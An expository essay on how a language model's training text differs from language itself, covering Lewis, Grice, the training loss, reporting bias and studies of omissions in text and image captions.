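# Text and language: what a language model's training text leaves out, and what can be recovered from it

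## Languages, texts and language models

A language model is a statistical model of text. Its developers gather a corpus, a particular collection of texts from web pages, books, code and other sources, and fit the model to it until the model predicts well how such texts continue. Large chat assistants start out as models of this kind. The people who wrote most of those texts wanted to communicate something to particular readers about a world they largely shared with them, but the corpus contains only the words. Linguists and philosophers were arguing about how words, meanings, speakers and situations are related long before anyone built such a model. Their distinctions matter here because "language" can mean several things, and what a model has learned depends on which one is meant.

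### Two senses of "language"

The philosopher David Lewis began the 1975 paper "Languages and Language" with a puzzle about two descriptions of a language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idiolects* (2004) explains. On the first, a language is a function that takes a sentence and returns a meaning. For "Snow is white", the meaning is roughly the condition under which that sentence is true. These functions are abstract objects, and there are infinitely many of them, most of which no human could learn. Some, for example, have infinitely large vocabularies. On the second description, a language is something a population does. French is what most people in France grew up speaking, and what Simone de Beauvoir wrote in.

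Lewis connected the two descriptions through the idea of a convention. A population uses a language L, understood as a function, when its members have a convention of truthfulness and trust in L. Being truthful in L means uttering a sentence only if you believe that what it means in L is so. Being trusting in L means believing what the sentences you hear mean in L. A convention is a regularity that nearly everyone follows, expects others to follow and has reason to follow because others do, although a different regularity would have served as well. All of this must also be common knowledge. Driving on the right is the stock example. Similarly, English speakers benefit greatly from pairing sentences with meanings as their neighbours do, but they would have benefited as much if they had all settled on Japanese.

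A finite person can master such a function only if the meaning of a long sentence follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. The function also needs inputs besides the sentence. "I was here yesterday" has no truth condition until someone supplies a speaker, a place and a day. Lewis allowed for both requirements. He also wanted to keep the abstract system separate from the facts about people that make it their language, writing in *General Semantics* that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics."

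A corpus is distinct from both the function and the practice. It contains strings without the meanings that the function assigns to them, and it is a product of the practice.

### Public language and internal grammar

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure had drawn a related distinction between *langue* and *parole*. *Langue* is the abstract structure of a language, the grammar and rules that exist independently of any one speaker, and *parole* is language as people speak and understand it in context. *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (2026), which gives these definitions, adds that Saussure thought both essential but that his successors tended to favour *langue*. Noam Chomsky later located this abstract structure in the mind. As Nissim (2026) describes in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, he separated competence, an internalised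 system of rules, from performance, the variable things people do with it.

Chomsky later preferred the terms I-language and E-language. An I-language ("I" for "internal" and "individual") is the knowledge of language in one speaker's mind, or that speaker's internal grammar. An E-language ("E" for "external"), or public language, is a language conceived as something outside the mind, such as the shared conventions of a community. Chomsky counted Saussure's *langue* as an E-language, along with Lewis's conventional pairing of sentences and meanings, although *langue* resembles I-language in being abstract and distinct from mere usage.

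Chomsky has two main reasons for studying only the internal kind of language. First, what people say depends on their grammar together with memory, attention, social habit and much else. Nobody is likely to find a theory that covers all of these, but a theory of the grammar alone may be possible. Second, children acquire their grammar from what he regards as far too little evidence, so he concludes that a good part of it must be innate. In his view, that part is a fact about human biology that no description of a community's habits would capture.

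Descriptions of the two kinds of language can differ even on ordinary sentences. Any description of the public language would include "Had lunch at Franky's earlier", but some theorists of the internal grammar set it aside as a learned exception, because a grammar that generated it would have to be much more complicated. The philosopher Dupre used this example to argue that models trained on usage are poor evidence about competence. Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, accepts much of that argument but concludes that such a model may be poor evidence about what is in a speaker's head and still be a useful scientific model of a public language. Grindrod is a pluralist, holding that languages as mental, social and abstract objects are each worth studying. Pluralism also seems sensible for studying language models, since a corpus could be good evidence about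 a community's conventions even if it is bad evidence about anyone's brain.

Public languages have untidy borders. Some dialects in the Netherlands are closer to those across the German border than to those on the Dutch coast, but they count as Dutch. The language variety is often a better unit. A variety is the form a language takes for a given group, purpose or period, such as a regional dialect, legal drafting or text messages between teenagers.

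### What a sentence means and what a speaker means

Linguists distinguish the syntax of a sentence from its semantics. Syntax concerns which strings of words are well formed and how their parts group together. "The dog chased the cat" is an English sentence, but "Dog the cat chased the" is not. Semantics concerns what a sentence means by the conventions of the language. Semanticists often state this meaning as the conditions under which the sentence is true, and these conditions determine what it entails. "The dog chased a cat" entails "The dog chased an animal" because the second sentence is true in every situation where the first is true.

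Pragmatics concerns what speakers and situations convey beyond the conventional meaning of the words. "Could you close the door?" has the form of a question about the hearer's abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that hearers usually respond by closing the door rather than answering "Yes".

Paul Grice, a British philosopher, gave the first systematic account of how hearers manage this. Talk, he proposed, is normally a cooperative activity. People expect each contribution to be the one that the purpose of the conversation calls for at that point, and this expectation is his cooperative principle. He spelled it out in four groups of maxims, which *Grice's System*, a course handout, lists in full:

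- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Grice imagined a referee who writes, of a candidate for an academic job, only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader concludes that the candidate is weak.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or what you have no adequate evidence for. A stranger on the platform who says "The last train has gone" lets you assume that she believes it and has some way of knowing.
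- Relation: be relevant. "I'm low on gas," says a driver, and a passer-by answers, "There is a station around the corner on Main St." The driver takes it that the station is open and has fuel, though the passer-by mentioned neither.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly. "She sold the car and moved to Leeds" suggests that the sale came first.

An implicature is what a speaker conveys in this way without saying it. Hearers can work it out by reasoning. In the letter, the referee has written only about the candidate's English and attendance. He is presumably still trying to be helpful, or he would not have written at all, and he must know that a hiring committee needs more than this. He could be holding back only if he had nothing good to report and did not want to write down something bad, and he knows the committee can see this. So he means that the candidate is no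 good, though the letter never says it. The inference starts from what he left out, compared with what someone in his position could have written.

A speaker can cancel an implicature but not an entailment. "There is a station around the corner, but it closes at six" is coherent, while "The dog chased a cat, but it didn't chase an animal" is a contradiction. The maxims can also conflict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most often when a speaker lacks the evidence for an answer as informative as the listener would like. Someone who asks where a friend is living and hears "somewhere in the south of France" will probably conclude that the speaker does not know the town.

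Sometimes the words of an utterance carry little of its message. Ludwig Wittgenstein described a builder who shouts "Slab!" to his fellow workers. By the conventions of English the word means only a slab, but the builder means that someone should bring him one. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, use the scene to separate conventional meaning from intended meaning, which is what a speaker means to convey by an utterance on a given occasion. Listeners get from the first to the second using context, which is everything apart from the utterance that speaker and listener can both use, including earlier talk and the physical and social setting. The intended meaning changes with the context, so "Slab!" is a warning when it comes from a worker who sees a load slipping off a crane.

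Cheng and Cotterell express this as a small probabilistic model. A context C influences which meaning M the speaker intends. The speaker then chooses an utterance U based on both, leaving unsaid what the context already makes plain, and a listener who shares the context infers M from U and C. A system trained on text alone has U but at most part of C. Transcripts and novels often preserve much of the preceding conversation, which is part of C, but the crane and the half-built wall are missing unless somebody wrote about them.

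The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that shared conventions explain how people understand even the literal meaning of what others say. In Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, Mrs Malaprop boasts of "a nice derangement of epitaphs", and her listener understands that she means a nice arrangement of epithets. He knows no convention that pairs "epitaphs" with epithets, so he has to work out her meaning on the spot. Davidson thought this happened constantly in ordinary conversation. A defender of Lewis can reply that the listener still takes her to be truthful in some language and uses general intelligence to find out which. On either account, understanding people requires more than knowing which meanings are paired with which sentences.

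### What a language model is trained to do

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A base model, in the definition of *Math for AI safety* (2026), is a neural network trained to predict the next token: its input is a stretch of text, and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text $t = t_1, \dots, t_n$ gives the probability of the whole:

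$$P_M(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_M(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it involves no assumption about grammar. A program that predicts the next token therefore also defines a probability distribution over entire texts.

Engineers use the word "language" in their own sense. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, treats a language as a probability distribution over strings and a language model as a second distribution built to approximate it. A clearer name for Resnik's "language" is the text distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different texts are produced. The text distribution assigns each string a number, whereas Lewis's function assigns it a meaning and a grammar classifies it as well formed or ill formed.

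The move from grammars to probabilities had a theoretical motive as well as a practical one. Cheng and Cotterell cite Gold's 1967 result that a learner who receives an endless stream of grammatical strings, and is never told which strings are ungrammatical, cannot in general be sure of arriving at the right grammar. Learning from such a stream becomes conceivable if the goal is to estimate the probabilities of strings rather than to separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones.

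Training adjusts the network to lower a quantity called the loss. For a single text it is

$$L(M,t) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_M(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that in fact came next. Averaged over texts drawn from the text distribution $D$, this is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\,[L(M,t)] = H(D) + \mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, P_M)$$

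$H(D)$ is the entropy of the text distribution, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training cannot change $H(D)$, so minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the divergence. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) also states this equivalence for models whose loss is slightly above the minimum achievable.

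Suppose that a builder's recorded shouts are "Slab!" three times in four and "Beam!" once in four. A model that gives each word a probability of 50 per cent has an average loss of 1 bit per shout. A model that gives "Slab!" 90 per cent is overconfident but has a slightly lower loss, about 0.94 bits. A model that gives "Slab!" exactly 75 per cent has the lowest possible loss, about 0.81 bits, which is the entropy of the shouts.

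So minimising the loss makes the model's distribution over texts match the distribution people produce. Nobody knows the true distribution, so developers use a very large sample in its place, as Resnik explains, which is why the make-up of the corpus matters so much. The formulas don't include M or C, the meaning and the context in Cheng and Cotterell's model. If "Slab!" were a warning on this site instead of an order, but the recorded shouts were the same, the best model and its loss would also be the same.

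A trained model can still contain information about meanings or situations. In a longer record, "Slab!" used as an order might be followed by "Thanks, put it here", and "Slab!" used as a warning might be followed by an accident report. A model that predicts such records well has to distinguish the two uses somehow. Resnik makes the general point by treating text as the observed part of a joint distribution, whose unobserved part is whatever goes on in people when they write. A model need not reproduce the unobserved part, but Resnik would find it "shocking" if models that approximate human text so closely had not captured important aspects of that part, including prejudices.

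Few people use a base model directly. Most use a model that has gone through post-training, which is further training on instructions, on human preferences between answers, or on checked outcomes such as whether a program runs. Some of this training supplies information that the original corpus lacked. Cheng and Cotterell note that when a person marks one answer as better than another, the mark carries a signal about whether communication succeeded.

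### From the world to the model

What a base model learns about anything outside text has to come to it along one route:

world → speaker's beliefs and aims → utterance in context → kept text → corpus → fitted model

Many things are true of the building site on a given morning. The slabs are grey and heavy, it rained in the night, and the east wall is half up. The builder notices some of this, is wrong about some of it, and wants a slab. He shouts one word, because the others can see the rest, and nobody writes the word down. In the evening he records in the site log how many slabs the crew laid. He does not record that slabs are heavy, since anyone reading the log would know that. This kind of gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them is called reporting bias. The log may stay in a drawer. If the firm puts it online, a web crawler may miss the page, or the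 people assembling the corpus may discard it as repetitive. Developers then fit a model to the strings that remain.

*Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) revives the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak's view that language is the totality of what people say and write, and that frequency of use governs it. On this view, grammatical rules are frequent patterns, exceptions are rare ones, and an error becomes the norm if it grows frequent enough. The history of Latin offers some support. Speakers used the verb *habere*, "to possess", with participles so often that its French descendant now marks the perfect tense, as in *il a chanté*, "he has sung". If Mańczak's view is right, a model that matches the frequencies of text is a complete model of language.

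Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, argues that these are models of text, not of *langue* or *parole*. The reason, long familiar in corpus linguistics, is that text frequencies mix facts about English with facts about the world and about what people care to discuss. "New York" appears in print far more often than "Dayton, Ohio" because more people live there, not because it is more grammatical. A model fitted to text frequencies reproduces this mixture.

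Milička has the stronger argument, at least about corpora. Even by Mańczak's definition, a corpus falls well short of a language, because most of what people say is never recorded, and what is recorded is not a random sample. Nissim's survey of Italian models shows how different the two can be. Only about 0.11 per cent of the two trillion tokens used to train Meta's LLaMA 2 were Italian. Several models regarded as Italian were built on models from the LLaMA family and learned their Italian largely from a set of about 50,000 instructions. One language model had generated these instructions in English from 175 human-written examples, and another had translated them. One is an exercise about anagrams in which the translated words are no longer anagrams. No Italian ever meant anything by these sentences, and Nissim asks in what sense the resulting models are models of Italian at all. Some critics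 say that language models in general are models only of their training data.

If text and language are different things, the difference may arise at several points on the way from the world to a model: people don't bother to say some things, the situation supplies others, and only some texts are kept. It is harder to tell how much of what is missing a reader could infer from text alone. The builder's assistant understands a whole request from one word, but he is standing on the site. Bender and Koller's octopus taps an undersea cable and picks up only the words passing through it. The example is meant to show that what words mean cannot be recovered without access to the situation in which they are used. Yet people leave traces of their meanings in what they write next, and a model's developers can give it more text than any person could read.

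## What writers leave unsaid

When the builder doesn't mention in his site log that slabs are heavy, he is following Grice's maxim of quantity, which rules out telling readers what they already know or can easily work out. Under the maxim of relation, he also leaves out facts his readers don't know but have no use for, such as the number of nails in the site fence. Counting the nails would also take an hour, and people often leave out what takes effort to find or say, even when somebody might have liked to know it.

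Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), measured how much writers' omissions distort text. In Google's phrase counts from about a trillion words of web pages, collected around 2006, "murdered" occurred nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". They also ran Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims about the world. It produced "a person may have eyes" almost a million times and "a person may have a spleen" fewer than 1,600 times. Cyc, a large hand-built database of common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that period in the database were famous.

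Whether people write a fact down depends partly on how surprising it is and partly on how much they care about it. People write "brown hair" more often than "red hair", although brown hair is ordinary, because they care what other people look like. Red hair is still mentioned far more often than its share of the population would suggest. A scratch on someone's left biceps is unusual, but hardly anyone would mention it. The balance between surprise and interest also varies with the kind of writing. Sports pages, for example, report matches far more often than any encyclopedia would.

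### From events to mentions

A simple relation connects how often something happens with how often it turns up in a corpus:

$$\text{expected mentions of } x = N(x) \times r(x)$$

$N(x)$ is the number of times $x$ happens, and $r(x)$ is its reporting rate, the chance that any one occurrence leads to a mention in the corpus. If writers mention the same event more than once, $r(x)$ is the average number of mentions per occurrence and can be greater than one.

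Suppose that one event happens 10,000 times and people report it once in every 100,000 occurrences, so its expected number of mentions is 0.1. Another event happens only once, but people report such events half the time, so its expected number of mentions is 0.5. The rare event has five times as many expected mentions as the common one, which happens 10,000 times as often.

A bigger corpus solves only part of this problem. With an expected 0.1 mentions of the common event, about nine in ten corpora would not mention it. A corpus a thousand times larger, collected in the same way, would have about 100 mentions of the common event and 500 of the rare one. A model could then learn that the common event exists, but the rare event would still be mentioned five times as often, because more text of the same kind doesn't change the reporting rates.

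Actual reporting rates differ by much more than in this example. Gordon and Van Durme set American crash statistics for 2006 beside their phrase counts:

| | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | about 2.7 |
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | about 0.4 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Its absolute values mean little, since people write about crashes from every year and country, but the ratios are more informative. A plane crash gets roughly 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, give a more extreme case. An American takes about 660 million breaths in a lifetime and has about a 4 per cent chance of dying by murder or accident. Yet the phrases they counted mention people being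 killed about seven times as often as people breathing. By these figures, a killing gets more than a hundred billion times as many mentions as a breath.

### Working back from mentions to events

A reader who knew the reporting rates could correct the distortion by dividing each count by its rate. In the first example, dividing 0.1 mentions by a rate of one in 100,000 gives the original 10,000 events. But the counts alone determine only the product of frequency and rate. If people seldom breathed but were more likely to write about it when they did, the counts could be exactly the same. The rates have to come from an independent record, such as the crash statistics, or from an assumption about how writers choose what to say.

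Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues, in *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (2011), built a system that assumes writers mention true facts, omit what readers can infer from the rest, and add a fact when its absence would mislead. A reporter who names the winner of a football game need not name the loser. But if a Canadian was born in Egypt, a reporter who mentions his birthplace has to add that he is Canadian, or readers will assume he is Egyptian. The system proposes rules about the world, such as "if one team won, the other lost", and pairs each with a rule about reporting, such as "if the story gives the winner, it omits the loser". It then adjusts the weights of all these rules to maximize the probability of the observed mentions and omissions.

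Their news stories about hijacked ships show how much the assumption matters. Of 41 stories, 25 gave only the country of the ship's owner or only the country of its flag, and 16 gave both. The two countries differed in 14 of those 16. A reader who assumed the omissions were random would conclude that almost nine ships in ten sail under a foreign flag. If reporters leave out the second country when it is the same as the first, the figure is 14 in 41, or about a third.

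On reports of real football games, the system recovered every record that the correct rules could have recovered, twice as many as a version that treated omissions as random. It did worse as writers left out more. In one test on artificial game reports, the training reports gave only about 42 per cent of the facts and none was complete. The system then rebuilt 41 per cent of games from equally terse reports, and one rule it had learned was that the home team always wins. When about six in ten training reports were complete, it rebuilt all the games, even from the tersest reports. So a learner can fill in what most writers omit if it has a reasonable number of complete texts and starts with the right idea of why other writers leave facts out.

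Text also contains indirect evidence of what people take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme point to sentences like "Both my legs hurt", which presupposes that the speaker has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. Nobody would remark that a tree had no branches unless trees usually had them. Because writers tend to mention what is unusual, their remarks are also evidence of what is usual, though sometimes weak evidence. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that pencils are not always blue, but doesn't indicate that many are yellow.

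A base model starts with none of Sorower and colleagues' principles, and its training objective doesn't require it to correct for reporting bias. If people write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", a model that matches the text distribution will too. Whatever it has learned about the usual color of bananas should show in other contexts, such as how it continues "Most bananas are". The results of tests for whether models overcome reporting bias therefore depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

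### The first tests on language models

Shwartz and Choi tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which were released in 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by present standards. They had the models complete phrases such as "The person is ..." and compared the scores for various actions with how often people actually do or undergo them. The models' scores were further from the real frequencies than raw phrase counts were (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.08 to 3.77, against 2.94 for the counts). RoBERTa, which was trained on web pages, gave "getting arrested" about twice its share of the phrase counts. The models had also learned some mundane facts. Given a prompt in which a man turned on a tap, an early GPT model continued with water running "in a steady stream", but GPT-2 continued with the man's blood spraying everywhere.

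They also tried to use the indirect evidence that Gordon and Van Durme had recommended. On a multiple-choice test of causes and effects, they had the models score sentences about unmet expectations, such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite", alongside plain statements of each outcome. The models couldn't use this evidence, and adding it usually lowered their accuracy. They associated onions with watering eyes, for example, but took so little account of "not" that they rated it plausible that a cook's eyes would, surprisingly, not water after he had run out of onions.

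Colour offers a cleaner test because people can say what colour things are. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowdworkers how often 521 common objects come in each of eleven colours. In Google's collection of scanned books, "green banana" was 332 per cent more frequent than "yellow banana". Writers used a colour word in about 6 per cent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in about 20 per cent of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as cars. The predictions of the text-only models, again from the GPT-2 generation, had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the phrase counts from the books, but only a little over 0.4 with the crowdworkers' answers. Models that had also learned from images did better. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand.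 The next year, *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) reported that making models larger did not help.

Much larger models did help. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on the same objects. Given five worked examples in the prompt, the biggest versions named the right colour for over 80 per cent of the single-colour objects, and the smallest GPT-3 did so for about 20 per cent. Picking the most frequent phrase in the books gave the right colour for 44 per cent. As the models got larger, their answers agreed more with people's, while their agreement with the phrase counts levelled off or fell.

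Liu and colleagues suggest that an object's colour may come up elsewhere in a longer passage rather than in the word just before its name, or that the models may have learned that "most", which was in the prompt, introduces what is typical. In either case, the information was in the corpus, but Paik and colleagues missed it because they counted only neighbouring words. That weakens their conclusion about text in general, although words can be a poor guide to colour even for people. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals matched the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

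### Captions and what they omit

Many models now learn from pictures as well as text, and people who describe pictures have their own habits of omission. Someone who posts a photograph from a football stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to record that 37 people are standing behind a field. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, use Grice's maxims to predict that captions will be short of four kinds of information:

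- Spatial relations. For a picture of a cat to the left of a dog, people write "a cat and a dog". "Left of" would give one animal an importance that nothing in the picture justifies, and it might mean the viewer's left or the dog's.
- Counts. Writing "six cats" takes more effort than "a group of cats", and few readers care about the difference.
- Negation. Nobody adds "there are no parrots" unless someone might have expected parrots.
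- Time. If a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to say that the ball will come down afterwards, and the writer may not know what happened before.

To check the prediction, they searched training data for phrases such as "left of", "seven", "not" and "before". They then read 100 examples of each kind from each collection to estimate how many really described something in the picture ("jeans under $25" does not). The estimates are percentages of all entries:

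| Collection | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B: descriptions attached to images on the web | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO: captions by paid annotators | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data, partly written by GPT-4 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo training data | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The spatial figure covers only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". Kamath and colleagues left out "on", which in web captions mostly appears in phrases like "on sale". A fuller list would raise the figure somewhat, but the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2 per cent of LAION captions, about thirty times as often as the four phrases combined in their spatial sense.

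They then tested models on four sets of pictures, each with a choice of answers. The spatial set has 412 photographs of two household objects, one on, under, or to the left or right of the other. The counting set has 507 pictures of between two and ten things. In the negation set, which has 800 pictures, the model has to choose the one property that the object in the picture lacks. In the temporal set, with 200, it has to decide whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

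| | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, largest version | 28.4 | 59.0 | 12.7 | 52.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0 | 87.8 | 49.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
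| People (estimate) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

OpenCLIP, which is trained to match pictures with their captions, scored below chance on negation because it ignored the word "not" and picked properties that the object did have. The closed models (the last four in the table) scored close to people on spatial relations but far below them on negation. Their developers have not published the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether they avoided the bias or paid annotators to supply what was missing. All four models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

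To measure the effect of scale, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP that differed in size, amount of training data (from 80 million to two billion pairs) and length of training. More computation did not improve performance on spatial and temporal questions. Performance on negation improved very slightly, with an error rate still around 87 per cent. Counting improved, but at that rate, reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered scores on everything except negation, which rose from 11.5 to 15.5 per cent.

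The paper's title is broader than this evidence. Kamath and colleagues point out that OpenCLIP can usually match a caption to its picture from "cat" and "dog" alone, so training does little to teach it "left of", even with captions that contain the phrase. LLaVA-1.5, which generates text, rose from 37.6 to 61.7 per cent on the spatial questions when its size roughly doubled. Still, the scaling results fit the explanation based on reporting rates, since two billion captions written with the same habits as 80 million will mention things in the same proportions.

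Changing the annotators' instructions had a much larger effect. Kamath and colleagues collected captions for 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. COCO's instructions, which ask for none of the four kinds of information, produced 8 captions with spatial relations, 23 with counts, 2 with negation and 2 with temporal information. Instructions that asked for all four produced 14, 39, 52 and 44. When the instructions only set a minimum of 50 words, annotators gave about twice as many spatial relations and counts, but still no negation or temporal information. People evidently could have supplied the missing facts but saw no reason to do so.

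It is less certain how much such captions would improve a model. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect them on a large scale, so they trained LLaVA-1.5 further on 26,000 existing examples, 39 per cent of which involved counting. The model's counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent when only 7 per cent of the same number of examples involved counting.

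Captions are also a special case because the reader has the picture, so the writer can leave out almost everything visible in it. A novelist has to say where the door is, and someone writing an assembly manual has to say which screw goes in first. The 0.1 per cent figure for spatial relations in LAION therefore doesn't show how rare they are in text as a whole.

### What textbooks make explicit

Large corpora contain plenty of writing meant to state what other writers assume. What counts as obvious depends on the reader, and people who write textbooks, encyclopedias and children's books write for readers who don't know yet. Sorower and colleagues noted that tutorial texts state general rules outright. A single general statement can also remove the need to infer a rate from how often writers mention an event. Shwartz and Choi took their figure of 23,040 breaths a day from a blog post by the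 US Environmental Protection Agency, and if that sentence is in a model's corpus, the rate doesn't have to be estimated from the breaths that novelists happen to mention. Even Gordon and Van Durme's examples of knowledge that people never state, such as that a physical object can't be in two places at once, are now in print because their paper lists them.

Recent work on text-only models partly supports this reply. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) found that such models learn a good deal about the visual world before they process any image. Their ability to reason about pictures came mostly from text with a lot of reasoning, and their perceptual knowledge from broad and varied text. The paper recommends deliberately mixing the two kinds of text, with more visual description, which would do for text roughly what Kamath and colleagues' instructions did for captions.

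Models can also distinguish between things that people almost never write about. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 phrases such as "baking a cake inside", each with a probable ending (an oven), an improbable one (an airfryer), an impossible one (a freezer) and a nonsensical one (a sigh). The probabilities that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models gave to the phrases separated the four groups and predicted how likely people thought the events were. A simpler statistical model without a neural network could do neither. However, *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that the predictions of 35 base models from ten families do not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. Neither study compares common events that people rarely mention with rare events that people often mention, which is where reporting bias should cause the most error.

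Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, come closer to that case. They asked people and models to judge everyday events that are all possible. For example, they asked how likely it is that someone thanking their boss means it, and how likely that the person is in tears. Across 2,354 such pairs, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Of 28 combinations of model and method, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on scored above 0.4 on both typical events (0.43) and atypical ones (0.51). Many of the questions were close calls, since most of the human raters found the typical event likely and the atypical one unlikely in only about 36 per cent of the newly written pairs. Still, published text gives the number of breaths people take in a day but probably not how often people who thank their boss mean it, so low scores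 are what one would expect if models rely on explicit statements to correct for reporting bias.

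## What the situation adds to the words

A customer who reads "Back in ten minutes" on a shop door knows which shop the note refers to and who will be back, though not when the ten minutes began. Someone who finds the same words in a corpus knows none of these things, and so is missing part of the message. Hardly anyone writes such facts down, whereas general facts that most writers take for granted, such as how many breaths people take in a day, often appear in a textbook.

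### What speakers leave to the situation

A model can learn from text how words like "I", "here" and "tomorrow" work, for instance that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. But to work out which person, place or day these words refer to, a reader also needs to know who was speaking, where and when. The purpose of an utterance can depend on the situation too. "Is that your car?" is small talk from a new neighbour, a request to move the car from someone whose drive it is blocking, and probably the first step in issuing a parking ticket from a traffic warden.

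Speakers of some languages can also drop words that English requires. *Recovering Dropped Pronouns in Chinese Conversations via Modeling Their Referents* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that Chinese speakers express the subject in 64 per cent of cases, compared with more than 96 per cent in English. *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) notes that linguists have called Chinese a "cool" language because so much of the meaning has to come from the surrounding discourse.

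People drop pronouns more in conversation than in formal writing. *Translating Pro-Drop Languages with Reconstruction Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2018) compared Chinese texts with their English versions. The Chinese subtitles left out about 27 per cent of the pronouns, compared with 7 per cent in the Chinese news. In one subtitle, a character praises some bread and asks whether the other person baked it, without a word for "it". A translation system of the time translated the question as "Are you baked?" When annotators put the missing pronouns back, the system's score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 31.8 to 36.7.

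Speakers who leave out what the situation supplies are being efficient, not careless. *Ambiguity in language networks* (2014) summarises an argument by Piantadosi and co-authors that when context is informative, any efficient code will look ambiguous out of context. If the listener can already see which loaf is meant, specifying it in words is wasted effort. *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context* (2020) makes the related claim that speakers use context to make up for ambiguous words. Some of that context is in the surrounding words, which a corpus can preserve.

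How much people say also depends on what else their listener might think they mean. In *Colors in Context*, Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) recruited 967 people online to play a game in pairs. Both players saw the same three patches of colour, and one had to tell the other which patch was the target. The messages averaged 1.7 words when the three colours were very different and 3.3 when they were all similar. A player who writes "the darker blue" is relying on the listener seeing a lighter blue too. Another wrote just "blue" although two patches were shades of blue, trusting the listener to choose the more typical one. Some uncertainty remained even though both players saw the same patches. Listeners picked the right one 97 per cent of the time when the colours were very different and 83 per cent when they were similar.

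A written record also loses tone of voice. "I really love this place!" can be sincere or sarcastic, whereas "Wow, the dog smells amazing after rolling around in the garbage!" is sarcastic however anyone says it. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used both examples in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, which studies how much information the sound of a sentence adds. They trained some classifiers on recordings of single sentences and others on the words alone, then estimated how much each reduced uncertainty about the speaker's meaning.

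Yadavalli and colleagues used 690 lines from television comedies. Half were sarcastic, so the initial uncertainty about whether a line was sarcastic was one bit, the same as for a coin toss. The recordings reduced that uncertainty by about 0.22 bits, compared with only about 0.02 for the words. Recordings also carried more than ten times as much information as words about the speaker's emotion, but only 2.4 times as much about whether a sentence was a question, since English word order usually shows that. The text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, and stronger ones might have extracted more information from the words. The researchers also expect that longer passages would help a great deal with sarcasm and emotion.

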